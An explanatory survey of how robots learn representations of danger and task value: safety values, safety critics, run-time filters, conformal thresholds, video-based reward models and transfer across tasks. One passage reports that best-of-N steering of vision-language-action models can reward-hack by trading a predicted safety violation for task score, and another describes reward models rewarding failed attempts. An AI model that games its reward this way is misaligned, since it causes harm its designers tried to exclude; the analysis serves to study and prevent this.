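# Hazard-aware representations for robots and other embodied AI: how danger and value are learned, used in planning and control, and carried to new tasks

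## What it means for a robot to represent danger and value

A robot acts on an internal representation of its sensor data. Work on hazard-aware representations tries to make that representation encode how close the current situation is to harm and how good it is for the task, because a planner or controller needs both. Control engineers have long computed closeness to harm from equations for vehicles and obstacles. Such equations are rarely available for robots that see through cameras and handle bags, liquids or hot pans, so a network has to learn both quantities from data.

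### A cart that can no longer stop

A cart is 3 m from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which for this cart is 16/4 = 4 m. A collision is therefore already certain, even though the cart hasn't touched anything yet. If it brakes immediately and as hard as it can, it still hits the wall one second later at 2 m/s. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) worked through the general case of a point robot on a line and concluded that the robot must treat the whole stretch of length v²/2a in front of an obstacle as forbidden, although every position in it is free of collision.

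In the example, the failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here contact with the wall. The unsafe set contains the failure set plus every state from which no action can avoid failure. At 3 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the cart is in the unsafe set but not in the failure set. At the same distance and 3 m/s, it can stop after 2.25 m, so the state must include speed as well as position. Roboticists know these unsafe states from *Inevitable collision states*, which defined them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. Control theorists call the unsafe set the backward reachable tube of the failure set. A hazard is a state, or an action in a state, that leads to harm. At 4.1 m from the wall and 4 m/s, immediate braking would still work, but rolling on for another tenth of a second is a hazard because the cart could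 then no longer stop in time.

A detector of present harm, such as a bumper switch or a classifier that recognises collisions in camera images, is of no use to this cart even if it is always right, because it fires at the moment of contact. Looking a short time ahead is not enough either. A planner that simulates half a second of full braking finds the cart still 1.25 m from the wall and accepts the state, even though the cart can't stop in time. Fraichard drew three requirements from cases like this: a robot should reason about its own dynamics, about how the objects around it will move, and over an unlimited stretch of time (in a static scene the stopping time is enough). If an obstacle approaches at speed w, the necessary distance rises to (v + w)²/2a, because the robot has to stop and then back away at the obstacle's speed. For a trolley rolling towards the cart at 1 m/s, the distance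 is 6.25 m.

He then examined the collision-avoidance methods of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair, and found that each broke at least one of the requirements. The robots had nevertheless run in crowds without noticeable collisions. He conjectured, while admitting it might sound provocative, that this was because the people around the robots had avoided them.

To act in time, a controller needs a number that turns negative at the edge of the unsafe set. The construction starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the cart, the distance to the wall will do, counted as negative beyond the wall. The safety value V(s) is then the best that any control can achieve for the worst moment still to come:

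V(s) = max over controls of [ min over future times t of ℓ(s(t)) ]

This definition of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory that computes such values, comes from *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), with slightly simplified notation. The cart's margin is +3 m, but its safety value is 3 − 4 = −1 m because it needs one metre more than it has to stop under full braking. At 5 m from the wall, the value would be +1 m. According to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the value is nonnegative where the robot can still avoid failure and negative where it cannot, given the specified dynamics and actuator limits. A network can learn this value from data using a recursion called the safety Bellman equation.

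Unlike a safety value, a safety critic depends on the policy, or way of choosing actions. It is a learned estimate of the (discounted) probability that an action leads to failure under that policy. Five metres from the wall, the cart has a safety value of +1 whoever drives it, but the safety critic for a driver who never brakes would still estimate a high risk of failure.

### From sensor readings to a latent

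The arithmetic above took distance and speed as known, but a real robot has to estimate them from sensor data. The state is a description of the situation that is complete enough to determine, given the next action, what can happen next. The observation is the part of the state that the sensors deliver. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a safety benchmark built on the engine of the video game Doom. Each observation in it is a single colour image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view, so a creature behind the agent is part of the state but does not appear in the observation. A policy maps the state, or in practice whatever the robot has observed of it, to a probability distribution over actions. A vision-language-action model is a policy made of a single network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions.

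An encoder is a network that turns sensor readings into a latent, a vector of numbers that planning and safety checks use. A world model encodes the observation and also predicts the next latent after an action, so a planner can try out sequences of actions without moving the robot.

Any information the encoder drops is lost to every later step. A sharp photograph taken 3 m from the wall looks the same whether the robot is moving at 1 m/s or 4 m/s, but the safety values are +2.75 and −1. More generally, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if two states share a latent, any check that uses only the latent and the proposed action gives the same result for both. The check is therefore wrong at least once if the action is safe in one state and harmful in the other. The encoders in that paper receive two consecutive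 frames along with measured position and velocity. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier on the network's internal activations, to find out what information a latent contains.

Task value is a learned estimate of how useful a state is for the task. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards through trial and error, this value is usually the expected sum of future rewards, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

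### Why danger and task value stay separate

Task value adds up over time, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one, whereas the safety value is a minimum over time, so nothing that happens after a crash can raise it. A designer can still include danger in the reward as a penalty, but must then decide how large to make it. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) notes that, for a robot reaching for a target among obstacles, low collision penalties can lead to reckless movements and high ones can discourage exploration.

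To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues trained one learning algorithm with four weights on harm, on the easiest level of each of their six games. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and should avoid the poisonous ones. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave and loses health when it falls. In Armament Burden, it carries weapons to a delivery zone and should not overload itself.

| Weight on harm | Remedy Rush (reward / harm) | Precipice Plunge (reward / harm) | Armament Burden (reward / harm) |
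|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 / 50.49 | 609.65 / 408.35 | 16.40 / 9.09 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 / 23.06 | 441.61 / 399.14 | 3.86 / 1.64 |
| 1.0 | 18.30 / 6.03 | 196.93 / 2.29 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 203.46 / 1.20 | 0.00 / 0.04 |

In the cave, harm barely changes between weights of 0.1 and 0.5, then nearly disappears at 1.0. The weapon carrier, however, almost stops working at 1.0. Someone who tuned the weight for one of these tasks would have to retune it for the next, and no setting guarantees that harm stays below a stated limit.

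The common alternative is to keep a separate cost signal with its own limit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this approach, called constrained reinforcement learning, as the standard formalism for safe exploration. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected accumulated cost below a threshold. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, the accompanying test suite, it acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a formalism. Environments in the *CRAX* benchmark (2026) still pair each reward with separate costs, for instance for hitting a solid obstacle, exceeding a speed limit or touching the ground with the wrong limb. Most of these costs mark a violation only when it occurs, so the agent has to learn which earlier states made it unavoidable.

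*ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should write a better reward instead of adding a separate danger signal and a new learning objective. The paper derives a penalty for unsafe states, proves that learning with it minimises the probability of visiting them, and gives an algorithm that estimates the penalty during training. This removes the need to tune the penalty by hand, at least for a single task. It helps less when a robot will get new goals, because the penalty is estimated from value functions learned for one reward and would presumably have to be estimated again for another. A description of where the walls are and how well the brakes work stays true when the destination changes, and this possibility of reuse seems a better reason to represent danger and value separately than avoiding hand-tuning.

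### Penalty, constraint, filter

Control can use an estimate of danger in three places. One is a planner with a world model, which runs many action sequences through the model, scores each by adding the remaining distance to the goal and a weighted prediction of danger, then executes the one with the lowest score. The weight can be changed after training, but progress toward the goal can still outweigh danger, so the planner will choose a plan that grazes the wall if the shortcut saves enough time.

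Danger can also enter as a constraint during learning. A common technique, the Lagrangian method, raises the weight on harm while the agent exceeds a set limit and lowers it once harm falls below that limit. Tomilin and colleagues compared learners on a game about blowing up barrels near bystanders. One that ignored harm earned 29.67 in reward and caused 14.28 in harm, while a refined Lagrangian learner earned 26.51 and caused 5.25. When the researchers set the limit to zero, so that a violation ended the episode or wiped out its gains, the plain Lagrangian learner became so cautious that its reward fell close to zero in five of the six games. The limit applies to expected harm over whole episodes, so the method does not forbid any single action. The caution also ends up inside the trained policy, so it cannot be reused in another policy.

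A safety filter checks each action at run time without changing the task policy. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a backup policy that keeps the system in the safe set, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed action when the monitor flags it. The simplest scheme switches to the backup policy at the boundary of the safe set. In principle this interferes as little as possible, but the robot can jerk back and forth when the task policy keeps proposing actions that lead towards the boundary. Filters built on control barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach unsafe states, make smoother corrections by computing the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

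The guarantee holds only for a system that starts inside the safe set. No filter can stop the cart at 3 m from hitting the wall, though braking halves its speed at impact. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, a filter also needs fresh state estimates, feasible alternatives to the refused action, and enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays. At 4 m/s, a quarter-second delay uses up one metre, which is all the spare distance of a cart 5 m from the wall.

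The choice of backup also affects which actions count as unsafe. Mootz and colleagues test a robot that is a ball in a maze, with braking as its backup. They label an action a hazard if the ball touches something during the action or the braking that follows. A cart that could steer might avoid a collision that braking alone would not prevent, so a filter that can only brake will refuse some actions that a better backup would have made harmless.

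### Setting the threshold

A learned monitor makes mistakes, and conformal calibration uses held-out examples to set its refusal threshold so that the rate of a chosen error stays bounded. Suppose a classifier gives every proposed action a danger score, and a filter refuses actions that score at or above the threshold. The error to limit is accepting a hazardous action. Mootz and colleagues had 598 held-out hazards, one from each recorded episode that contained any, and wanted to accept at most 2% of new hazards (δ = 0.02). The threshold is the k-th smallest score among the held-out hazards, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down and n is the number of held-out hazards. Here 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, so k is 11 and the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

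If nothing distinguishes the new hazard from the 598 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places when all the scores are ranked, ties aside. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest 11 places, and the chance of that is 11/599, or 1.84%. If the threshold were the 12th smallest score, the chance would be just over 2%. Since k must be at least 1, stricter levels require more data, so a level of 0.02 requires at least 49 hazards and a level of 0.001 requires at least 999. The bound is the same even if the classifier is poor.

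The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the scores doesn't change their joint distribution. This holds if the calibration hazards and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution and the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration scores. A robot can easily violate this condition. For example, Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave the extension to actions proposed by a planner for future work. Adaptive conformal inference, a variant, keeps adjusting during operation and bounds the long-run average error rate instead. The original bound is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with a particular set can be higher. It covers only one hazardous proposal at a time. For ten such proposals in a single run, the guaranteed probability of accepting none falls to 80%.

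The bound also does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses, so a filter that refused everything would satisfy it. In the maze, three filters calibrated at the same level of 0.02 refused 16%, 30% and 32% of the safe actions. About 17% of the logged actions were hazards, so out of 1,000 actions each filter would let through three or four hazards but block from about 134 to about 265 safe actions, depending on the filter. An error bound alone is therefore weak evidence that a representation of danger is good.

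### Five kinds of change

A claim that a learned danger signal generalises to new tasks can refer to at least five kinds of change, and a signal may still work after one but fail after another.

A robot may get a new policy, meaning that a different planner or controller proposes its actions. The safety value assumes the best available control, so in principle it remains correct for any policy, whereas a safety critic applies only to the policy it was trained for. In practice, a new policy also takes the robot into states that the training data hardly cover, and an earlier conformal bound may no longer hold because the hazards come from a different distribution.

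In theory, a new goal is the mildest case. If the cart is sent to another corner of the hall, its task value has to change, but the walls and brakes stay the same, so the failure set and the unsafe set do too. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* as a family of tasks with different rewards and one shared constraint.

A change in appearance, such as a repainted wall or dimmer lights, alters the encoder's input but not the physics, so the true safety value stays the same. The latent representation may still change, and whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

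New dynamics are riskier because they can enlarge the unsafe set without changing the failure set. If a load halves the cart's braking to 1 m/s², the cart needs 8 m to stop instead of 4, even though the wall has not moved. Qadri and colleagues show that this can mislead methods that infer a constraint from safe demonstrations. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid every state from which failure is inevitable, so the demonstrations look the same whichever of the two sets the expert had in mind. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, the inferred constraint is the unsafe set under the expert's dynamics. A constraint learned from drivers of the empty cart would therefore let the loaded cart get far too close to the wall, and one learned from the loaded cart would restrict the empty cart unnecessarily.

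Last, a new hazard may change the failure set itself, as when a stairwell opens in a floor that had none, or the cart now carries full glasses and must not brake hard. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds on a scheme in which a domain expert first specifies the failure set, and the computation then yields the safety value and a policy that avoids failure as far as possible. The computation cannot supply a kind of harm that nobody specified, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as a person, new labelled examples, or a model that already holds some general knowledge of what breaks, burns or spills.

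## Learning task value from video: value-implicit pre-training and robot value models

The order of frames in videos of people doing tasks can be used to learn task value without progress labels. In a clip that ends with a closed drawer, for example, later frames are usually closer to that goal than earlier ones. Frame order doesn't indicate danger, because the frames are ordered the same way whether or not someone nearly knocks over a glass.

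### Distance to a goal image

A simple way to give a robot a task is to show it a picture of the finished result and reward it according to how similar its current camera image is to that picture. Comparing raw pixels works badly, since most tasks don't require every pixel to match. In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) instead compared latents, the representations that a learned encoder produces from the images. Their network encodes the current and goal images, predicts how a sequence of actions would change the current latent, and adjusts the actions until the predicted final latent is close to the goal's. During training, the researchers compared the resulting actions with an expert's and updated the encoder so that the planned actions would match the expert's more closely.

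They used the resulting distance as a reward for new goals and for other simulated bodies, moving from a point robot to a legged "ant" and from a three-link arm to a seven-link one. Training still required demonstrations with recorded actions. *Plan2vec* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement by linking similar images into a graph and training latent distances to match the shortest paths through it. In a room divided by a wall into a C-shaped corridor, the learned distance between the corridor's two ends was large because it reflected how far the robot had to travel. Planning with this distance succeeded in 80% of trials there, compared with 53% for the latents of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input images.

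### Value-Implicit Pre-training

Both methods learned from images of the setting where the agent would later act. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, used no robot data. They trained an image encoder, without action labels or text descriptions, on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. To their knowledge, theirs was the first successful visual reward learned entirely from data outside the robot's domain.

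Let φ be the encoder, g the last frame of a clip, and d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ the distance between the latents of frame o and of g. The task value of o is −d(o). Value-Implicit Pre-training, or VIP, samples clips of varying length from the videos and minimises

L(φ) = (1 − γ) · E[ d(o₀) ] + log E[ exp( 1 + γ·d(o′) − d(o) ) ]

Here o₀ is the first frame of a clip, o and o′ are two consecutive frames, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is an average over the sampled clips. If o is already the goal, the 1 becomes 0. (In the paper's final formula the two distances in the exponent carry the opposite signs. The signs here follow from the derivation that leads up to it.)

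The first term pulls the beginning of a clip towards its end. The second grows quickly when o is less than one step further from the goal than o′, so it pushes earlier frames away. Together, they make the distance approximate the discounted number of frames left. With γ = 0.9, frames one, two and three steps before the end would ideally be at distances of 1, 1.9 and 2.71 from it.

This formula contains no actions, although Ma and colleagues started from a reinforcement learning problem in which a person chooses movements to reach g. When the dynamics are deterministic, that problem has an equivalent dual form that contains only a value function and pairs of consecutive images.

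For a new task, the user supplies a goal image and leaves the encoder unchanged. The reward for one step is the reduction in distance:

R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁)

A step that reduces the distance from 6.0 to 5.4 therefore receives a reward of 0.6, and a step away from the goal receives a negative reward.

The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen on 12 robot-arm tasks, each seen from three camera angles, for 36 visual tasks in all. A planner tried action sequences in the simulator itself, which ruled out errors from a learned world model, and chose among them by VIP reward. It solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more sequences. With encoders trained for other purposes, trying more sequences often made the results worse, because the planner found images that were close to the goal in latent space without advancing the task. Reinforcement learning with VIP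 reached 40%. When the researchers kept the VIP latents but rewarded only the completed task, the robot learned none of the tasks, which suggests that much of VIP's benefit came from rewarding step-by-step changes in distance to the goal.

The researchers collected about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks on a real arm. One set of policies simply imitated the demonstrations, while another gave more weight to steps with a high learned reward. R3M, the comparison in the last column, is an encoder trained on the same video collection with text descriptions added.

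| Task (success in 10 runs) | VIP, plain imitation | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Place a melon | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

With only ten runs per cell, the results have wide margins of error, but the methods clearly differ on the two harder tasks. An encoder trained only on the 20 demonstrations failed at every task, and the robot's hardware safety check cut off almost all of its motions. These experiments cover two of the five kinds of change in the previous section, namely new goals and a large change in appearance from human hands to a robot arm. The reward and the latents transferred, but each policy still needed demonstrations or practice on its own task.

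### Value and reward models in 2025 and 2026

VIP needs a photograph of the finished task. Its successors mostly take a written instruction and build on vision-language models, networks pre-trained on large amounts of images and text. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model with such a value function. For each camera image and instruction, the value function predicts the negative of the number of steps left until success. Each step has a reward of −1, and a further large constant is subtracted if the episode ends in failure.

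This value function scores recorded actions by their advantage, meaning how much better things went than predicted, but doesn't choose actions while the robot is working. If the function predicts 60 remaining steps, and 50 steps later predicts 5 more, the robot is on course to need 55 steps instead of 60, so the actions have an advantage of +5. During training, the policy receives each recorded action with a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. At run time, the policy receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. Actions from a person who took over to correct the robot always get the positive label.

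After practice on the robot, successful completions per hour more than doubled for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and the failure rate on these tasks fell by about half. But the company fine-tuned both the value function and the policy on data from each target task, so these results are weak evidence about performance on unseen tasks. The closest result to a held-out test is a demonstration in which the robot folded unfamiliar items in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

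Danger can affect this value only through the success label. In the espresso task, spilling the coffee and taking longer than 200 seconds both count as failures and receive the same constant penalty, so the value doesn't indicate whether the robot is about to spill or is merely too slow.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence for tasks outside the training data. It presents a general-purpose reward model trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. For every frame of a video, the model predicts how much of the instruction the robot has completed, from 0 to 1, and whether the task is done. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Comparisons make failed attempts usable for training, because a successful attempt at the same task is clearly better even when it is hard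 to say whether the failed one was 40% or 60% complete. The researchers also played clips backwards to imitate lost progress, and paired videos with the wrong instruction to teach the model to give mismatches no reward.

They then tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions, made with six kinds of body, including human hands. Three of the six were absent from the training data. One measure is the correlation between predicted progress and the order of frames in successful videos. Another, Kendall's τ, compares the model's ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts with the true ranking. Both have a maximum of 1.

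| Version of *Robometer* | Frame order | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress prediction only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons of videos | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The three versions perform almost the same on frame order, but the first is much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one, which is what a robot learning from the reward needs. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) likewise notes that temporal ordering, success detection and policy performance validate different properties. Average accuracy can also hide weaknesses. The 8-billion-parameter model in *RoboReward* (2026) had the lowest average error of 22 models when scoring progress from 1 to 5. Its error averaged 0.665 points overall but 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot.

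Liang and colleagues used *Robometer*, without training it further, to improve an existing robot policy on the real robot. Success rose from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task within 45 minutes and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With a smaller model from the *RoboReward* family, success reached 55% on the first task and 20% on the second. The policy trained with *Robometer* also learned to avoid some of its earlier collisions, so a reward for progress can make a robot safer when an accident would interfere with the task.

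*Robometer* detected failures in new scenes with an average F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and both missed failures and false alarms lower the score. On towel folding it scored only 0.58. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot made too little progress. *Robometer* detects failures only from what the video shows, whereas some other detectors use the policy's internal activations.

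### Two routes past a glass

An accident that does not disrupt the task is harder to detect. In an invented example, a robot arm has to carry a cup to the sink while a wine glass stands at the edge of the counter. The direct route takes 20 steps but passes so close to the glass that the arm knocks it down in one run out of ten. A detour takes 30 steps and stays well clear of the glass. Both routes end with the cup in the sink and the glass out of the camera's view.

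The VIP reward for a whole route is a sum of reductions in distance. The intermediate distances cancel, leaving the starting distance minus the final distance. If these are 12 and 0, the direct route and the detour both earn 12, whatever happened to the glass. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and even progress, the direct route earns 10.9 and the detour 10.4, so discounting favours the faster route. A near miss carries no penalty, and a broken glass would affect the undiscounted total only if it altered the final image enough to change its latent representation.

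If the success label records only where the cup ends up, a value function that counts steps gives −20 for the direct route and −30 for the detour. A stricter rater could count a broken glass as a failure, which would change the direct route's average to −20 − 0.1·C, where 0.1 is the chance of a failure and C is the penalty for one. At C = 50 the direct route is still better, at −25. At 100 the two routes tie, and at 200 the detour is better. The choice of route then depends on a penalty that the designer must tune, as in the games of Tomilin and colleagues.

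A safety value depends on the worst moment of a route. On the direct route, this is when the arm passes the glass. If a planner requires more clearance than the arm has at that moment, and compares progress only among the remaining routes, it takes the detour.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, ran three existing reward models on videos of robots that people had already scored, and counted how often model and person agreed on which of two attempts was better. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of the pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for tool use. Random guessing would give 50%. The human scores cover clumsiness and shortcuts as well as danger, so these figures don't isolate safety. Two of the videos come closer to the glass example. In one, a robot was told to lift a lid without touching a bowl and knocked the lid into the bowl, yet all three models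 gave high rewards. In the other, nuts spilled beside the plate while two of the models kept raising the reward.

Tian and colleagues attribute the models' shortcomings to training data that consist almost entirely of successes. Cameras also miss force, touch and sound, which the models might need, but they note that people judged the same behaviour without those signals. They also tested giving one of the models examples of failure along with the video to be scored. Written descriptions of failures barely helped, but videos of real failures raised agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a frame-by-frame reward for the failed attempt raised agreement by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

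*Robometer* was not among the models tested. Its training on failures should help, and in one example its progress estimate falls sharply when the robot drops a marker. But dropping the marker undoes the task, so the example doesn't show whether the estimate would also fall if a robot broke a wine glass while still carrying a cup to the sink. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which presents a similar reward model, states that the model is no substitute for robot safety mechanisms.

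A simulator can track the glass's condition separately. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when force, temperature or liquid exceeds what the object can withstand. GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%. This shows that a robot can have a high success rate and still cause damage often, though it doesn't test a progress score. In a more direct test, a robot learned from scratch to place a plate. It almost never completed the task safely when trained with the task reward alone, but adding a penalty for damage raised safe completion to over 80% of runs.

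The damage signal also helped on a real arm. The researchers removed every simulated demonstration in which an object's health had fallen below 95, trained policies on the rest, and had the arm shelve a cereal box among fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. These policies behaved unsafely in 15% of runs, compared with 75% for policies trained on demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the health scores. Task completion was about the same, at 75% and 70%. The tests included only 20 runs per method. Someone also has to set the damage limits for each object by hand.

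Separate task and safety scores can still recreate the problem when a planner adds them. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a verifier predicts five control steps for each candidate action. The safety score is minus the number of predicted violations divided by five, with a minimum of −1. The task score ranges from −1 to 1, and each score has a weight of 0.5. One predicted violation therefore lowers the total by 0.1, so a candidate with one violation still outscores a violation-free candidate if its task score is more than 0.2 higher.

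## Carrying learned danger from one task to another: safety critics and safety representations

A robot that learns by trial and error has to fail, often many times, before it can predict failure. If its estimate of danger still holds when the task changes, most of these failures can happen in a setting where a fall or a dropped object does little damage. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in simulation with a safety critic, a learned estimate of the probability of failure. They trained the critic together with a policy on an easier task, then used the critic to restrict which actions the policy could try while learning a harder one.

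### How a safety critic learns

The critic needs only one label per state, c, which is 1 if the robot has failed, for instance by falling over, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and would next take action a′. Training then moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor.

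Suppose γ is 0.9 and a legged robot stumbles, then falls three steps later. In the fallen state c is 1, so the target is 1. One step earlier c is 0 and the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Two steps before the fall it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and three steps before, at the stumble, it is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The critic reaches these values gradually. If all its estimates start at 0, the first round of updates raises only the estimate for the fallen state, and each later round extends the increase one step further back. If the robot fell after only half of such stumbles and stayed upright after the rest, the estimate at the stumble would settle at about 0.36.

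The discount makes distant failures look improbable. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and refused actions with an estimate above 0.1. A certain fall six steps ahead then scores 0.7⁶ = 0.118, but a certain fall seven steps ahead scores 0.082, so the action would be allowed even with a perfect critic. This is harmless only if the robot can still prevent the fall in the last six steps. With γ = 0.9, the same threshold would catch a certain fall up to 21 steps ahead.

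The estimate also depends on what the robot does after the action. Early in training the policy moves almost at random, so even a careful step often precedes a fall, and a critic trained on all of that experience would rate careful steps as dangerous too. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collected the critic's data with a restricted policy, which takes only actions that the critic rates below the threshold. They favoured actions just below it, so that the robot explored the border between safe and unsafe behaviour. But when computing the target, they drew a′ from the unrestricted policy, because the early critic overestimated danger so much that it rated most safe actions above the threshold.

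On the new task, the robot starts with the pre-trained policy. At each step it samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and picks among the rest, or takes the least risky one if none passes. The policy's training objective also penalises risky actions. The published algorithm no longer updates the critic in this phase.

### The transfer tests of 2020

A simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur first learned to run at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. With the critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning. It fell about three times as often when trained with the same algorithm without a critic. In another version of the test, the target speed stayed at 0.3 m/s, but the friction under the feet rose by 25%.

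In the manipulation test, a simulated five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn, then had to rotate it an eighth of a turn further. It dropped the cube less often with the critic than with the other methods. But the algorithm without a critic became better at the task, and the researchers acknowledge that their restricted policy can be too cautious here.

In the navigation test, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge with lava on both sides or take a longer way round. It fell into the lava only 1% of the time during learning. With a threshold of 0.05 it walked round the lava, and with a threshold of 0.2 it took the bridge. A designer still has to choose a number, as with the penalty for the broken wine glass, but a limit on a discounted probability is easier to interpret than a penalty.

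Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the robot tries on the new task keeps its discounted failure probability below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that every state short of failure offers an action that avoids failure at the next step. The cart from the first section violates the second condition, since no action can keep it off the wall just before contact. The proof also assumes that the pre-training data cover all states and actions of the new task, which removes most of the difficulty of transfer. A robot running at 0.4 m/s reaches states that it seldom reached at 0.3 m/s, and pre-training doesn't guarantee that the critic is accurate there. The evidence for transfer therefore comes from the experiments, which tested only modest changes, all in simulation.

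Later work has changed both how danger is predicted and how the robot responds to the prediction. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train several critics to predict whether a walking robot will avoid failure over a fixed number of coming steps, and combine their estimates conservatively to allow for uncertainty. A filter then changes the action only as much as needed to improve the predicted safety. In simulation, this reduced catastrophic failures under noisy actions, pushes and changed terrain. For robot manipulation, *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a world model to look a few steps ahead while the policy is still improving. If the predicted danger exceeds a limit, a separate recovery policy chooses the action.

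### Predicting the number of steps to a violation

With γ = 0.9, a safety critic's estimate of 0.81 can mean a certain failure in two steps or a 90% chance of failure at the next step. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue that a single number cannot distinguish such cases. Their steps-to-cost model predicts a probability distribution over the number of steps until the robot next enters a state that incurs a cost, up to a fixed horizon. The last part of the distribution is the probability that the robot enters no such state within that horizon.

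The labels come from the robot's own episodes. If it enters a hazard zone at step 50, the state at step 44 gets the label 6. In the navigation tasks, Mani and colleagues used a horizon of 80 steps and grouped the steps in fours, so the model outputs 20 probabilities, one per group, and a label of 6 belongs to the second group. If an episode contains no violation, all its states get the label 80. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct group, so the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69 as that probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

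The policy then receives the 20 probabilities as extra inputs, alongside its usual sensor readings or, with camera images, the output of the image encoder. Unlike Srinivasan's critic, the model doesn't block any actions. The policy learns from rewards and costs how to respond to the probabilities, so it can learn to ignore them, and they add no guarantee of safety.

Mani and colleagues call the representation state-centric, arguing that some states, such as driving in the wrong lane, are dangerous under any policy. But the labels record what happened under the policies the robot followed. The model learns from a store of recent experience, which mixes data from many versions of the policy and discards the oldest. If most of these versions had failed to brake the cart, the model would predict an early collision even from five metres away, where the safety value is positive. The representation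 is less tied to a single policy than a safety critic is, but it still depends on how the robot has been behaving.

Mixing experience from many policies did help in a comparison on a single task. Mani and colleagues gave one policy the expected likelihood of a violation under the current policy as an input, and it did no better than without it. They attribute this to their learning algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which already estimates future cost for its own updates. Giving the policy a distribution learned only from the current policy's episodes improved the results, and a distribution learned from recent experience under many policies improved them more.

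### Over-caution after early failures

The extra inputs are meant to address a problem with penalties. An untrained robot fails often, and if each failure brings a large penalty, it may learn to avoid nearly everything before it discovers which actions earn rewards. It then stops exploring, so it collects no experience that could correct the mistake.

Mani and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. A standard learning agent soon assigned low values to all squares and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended at its 100-step limit. A second agent also received each square's distance to the nearest water. It learned low values for squares next to the water and higher values for squares further away, kept exploring and found the goal. The distances were exact, so the example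 shows that knowing them helps but does not test whether a network can learn them.

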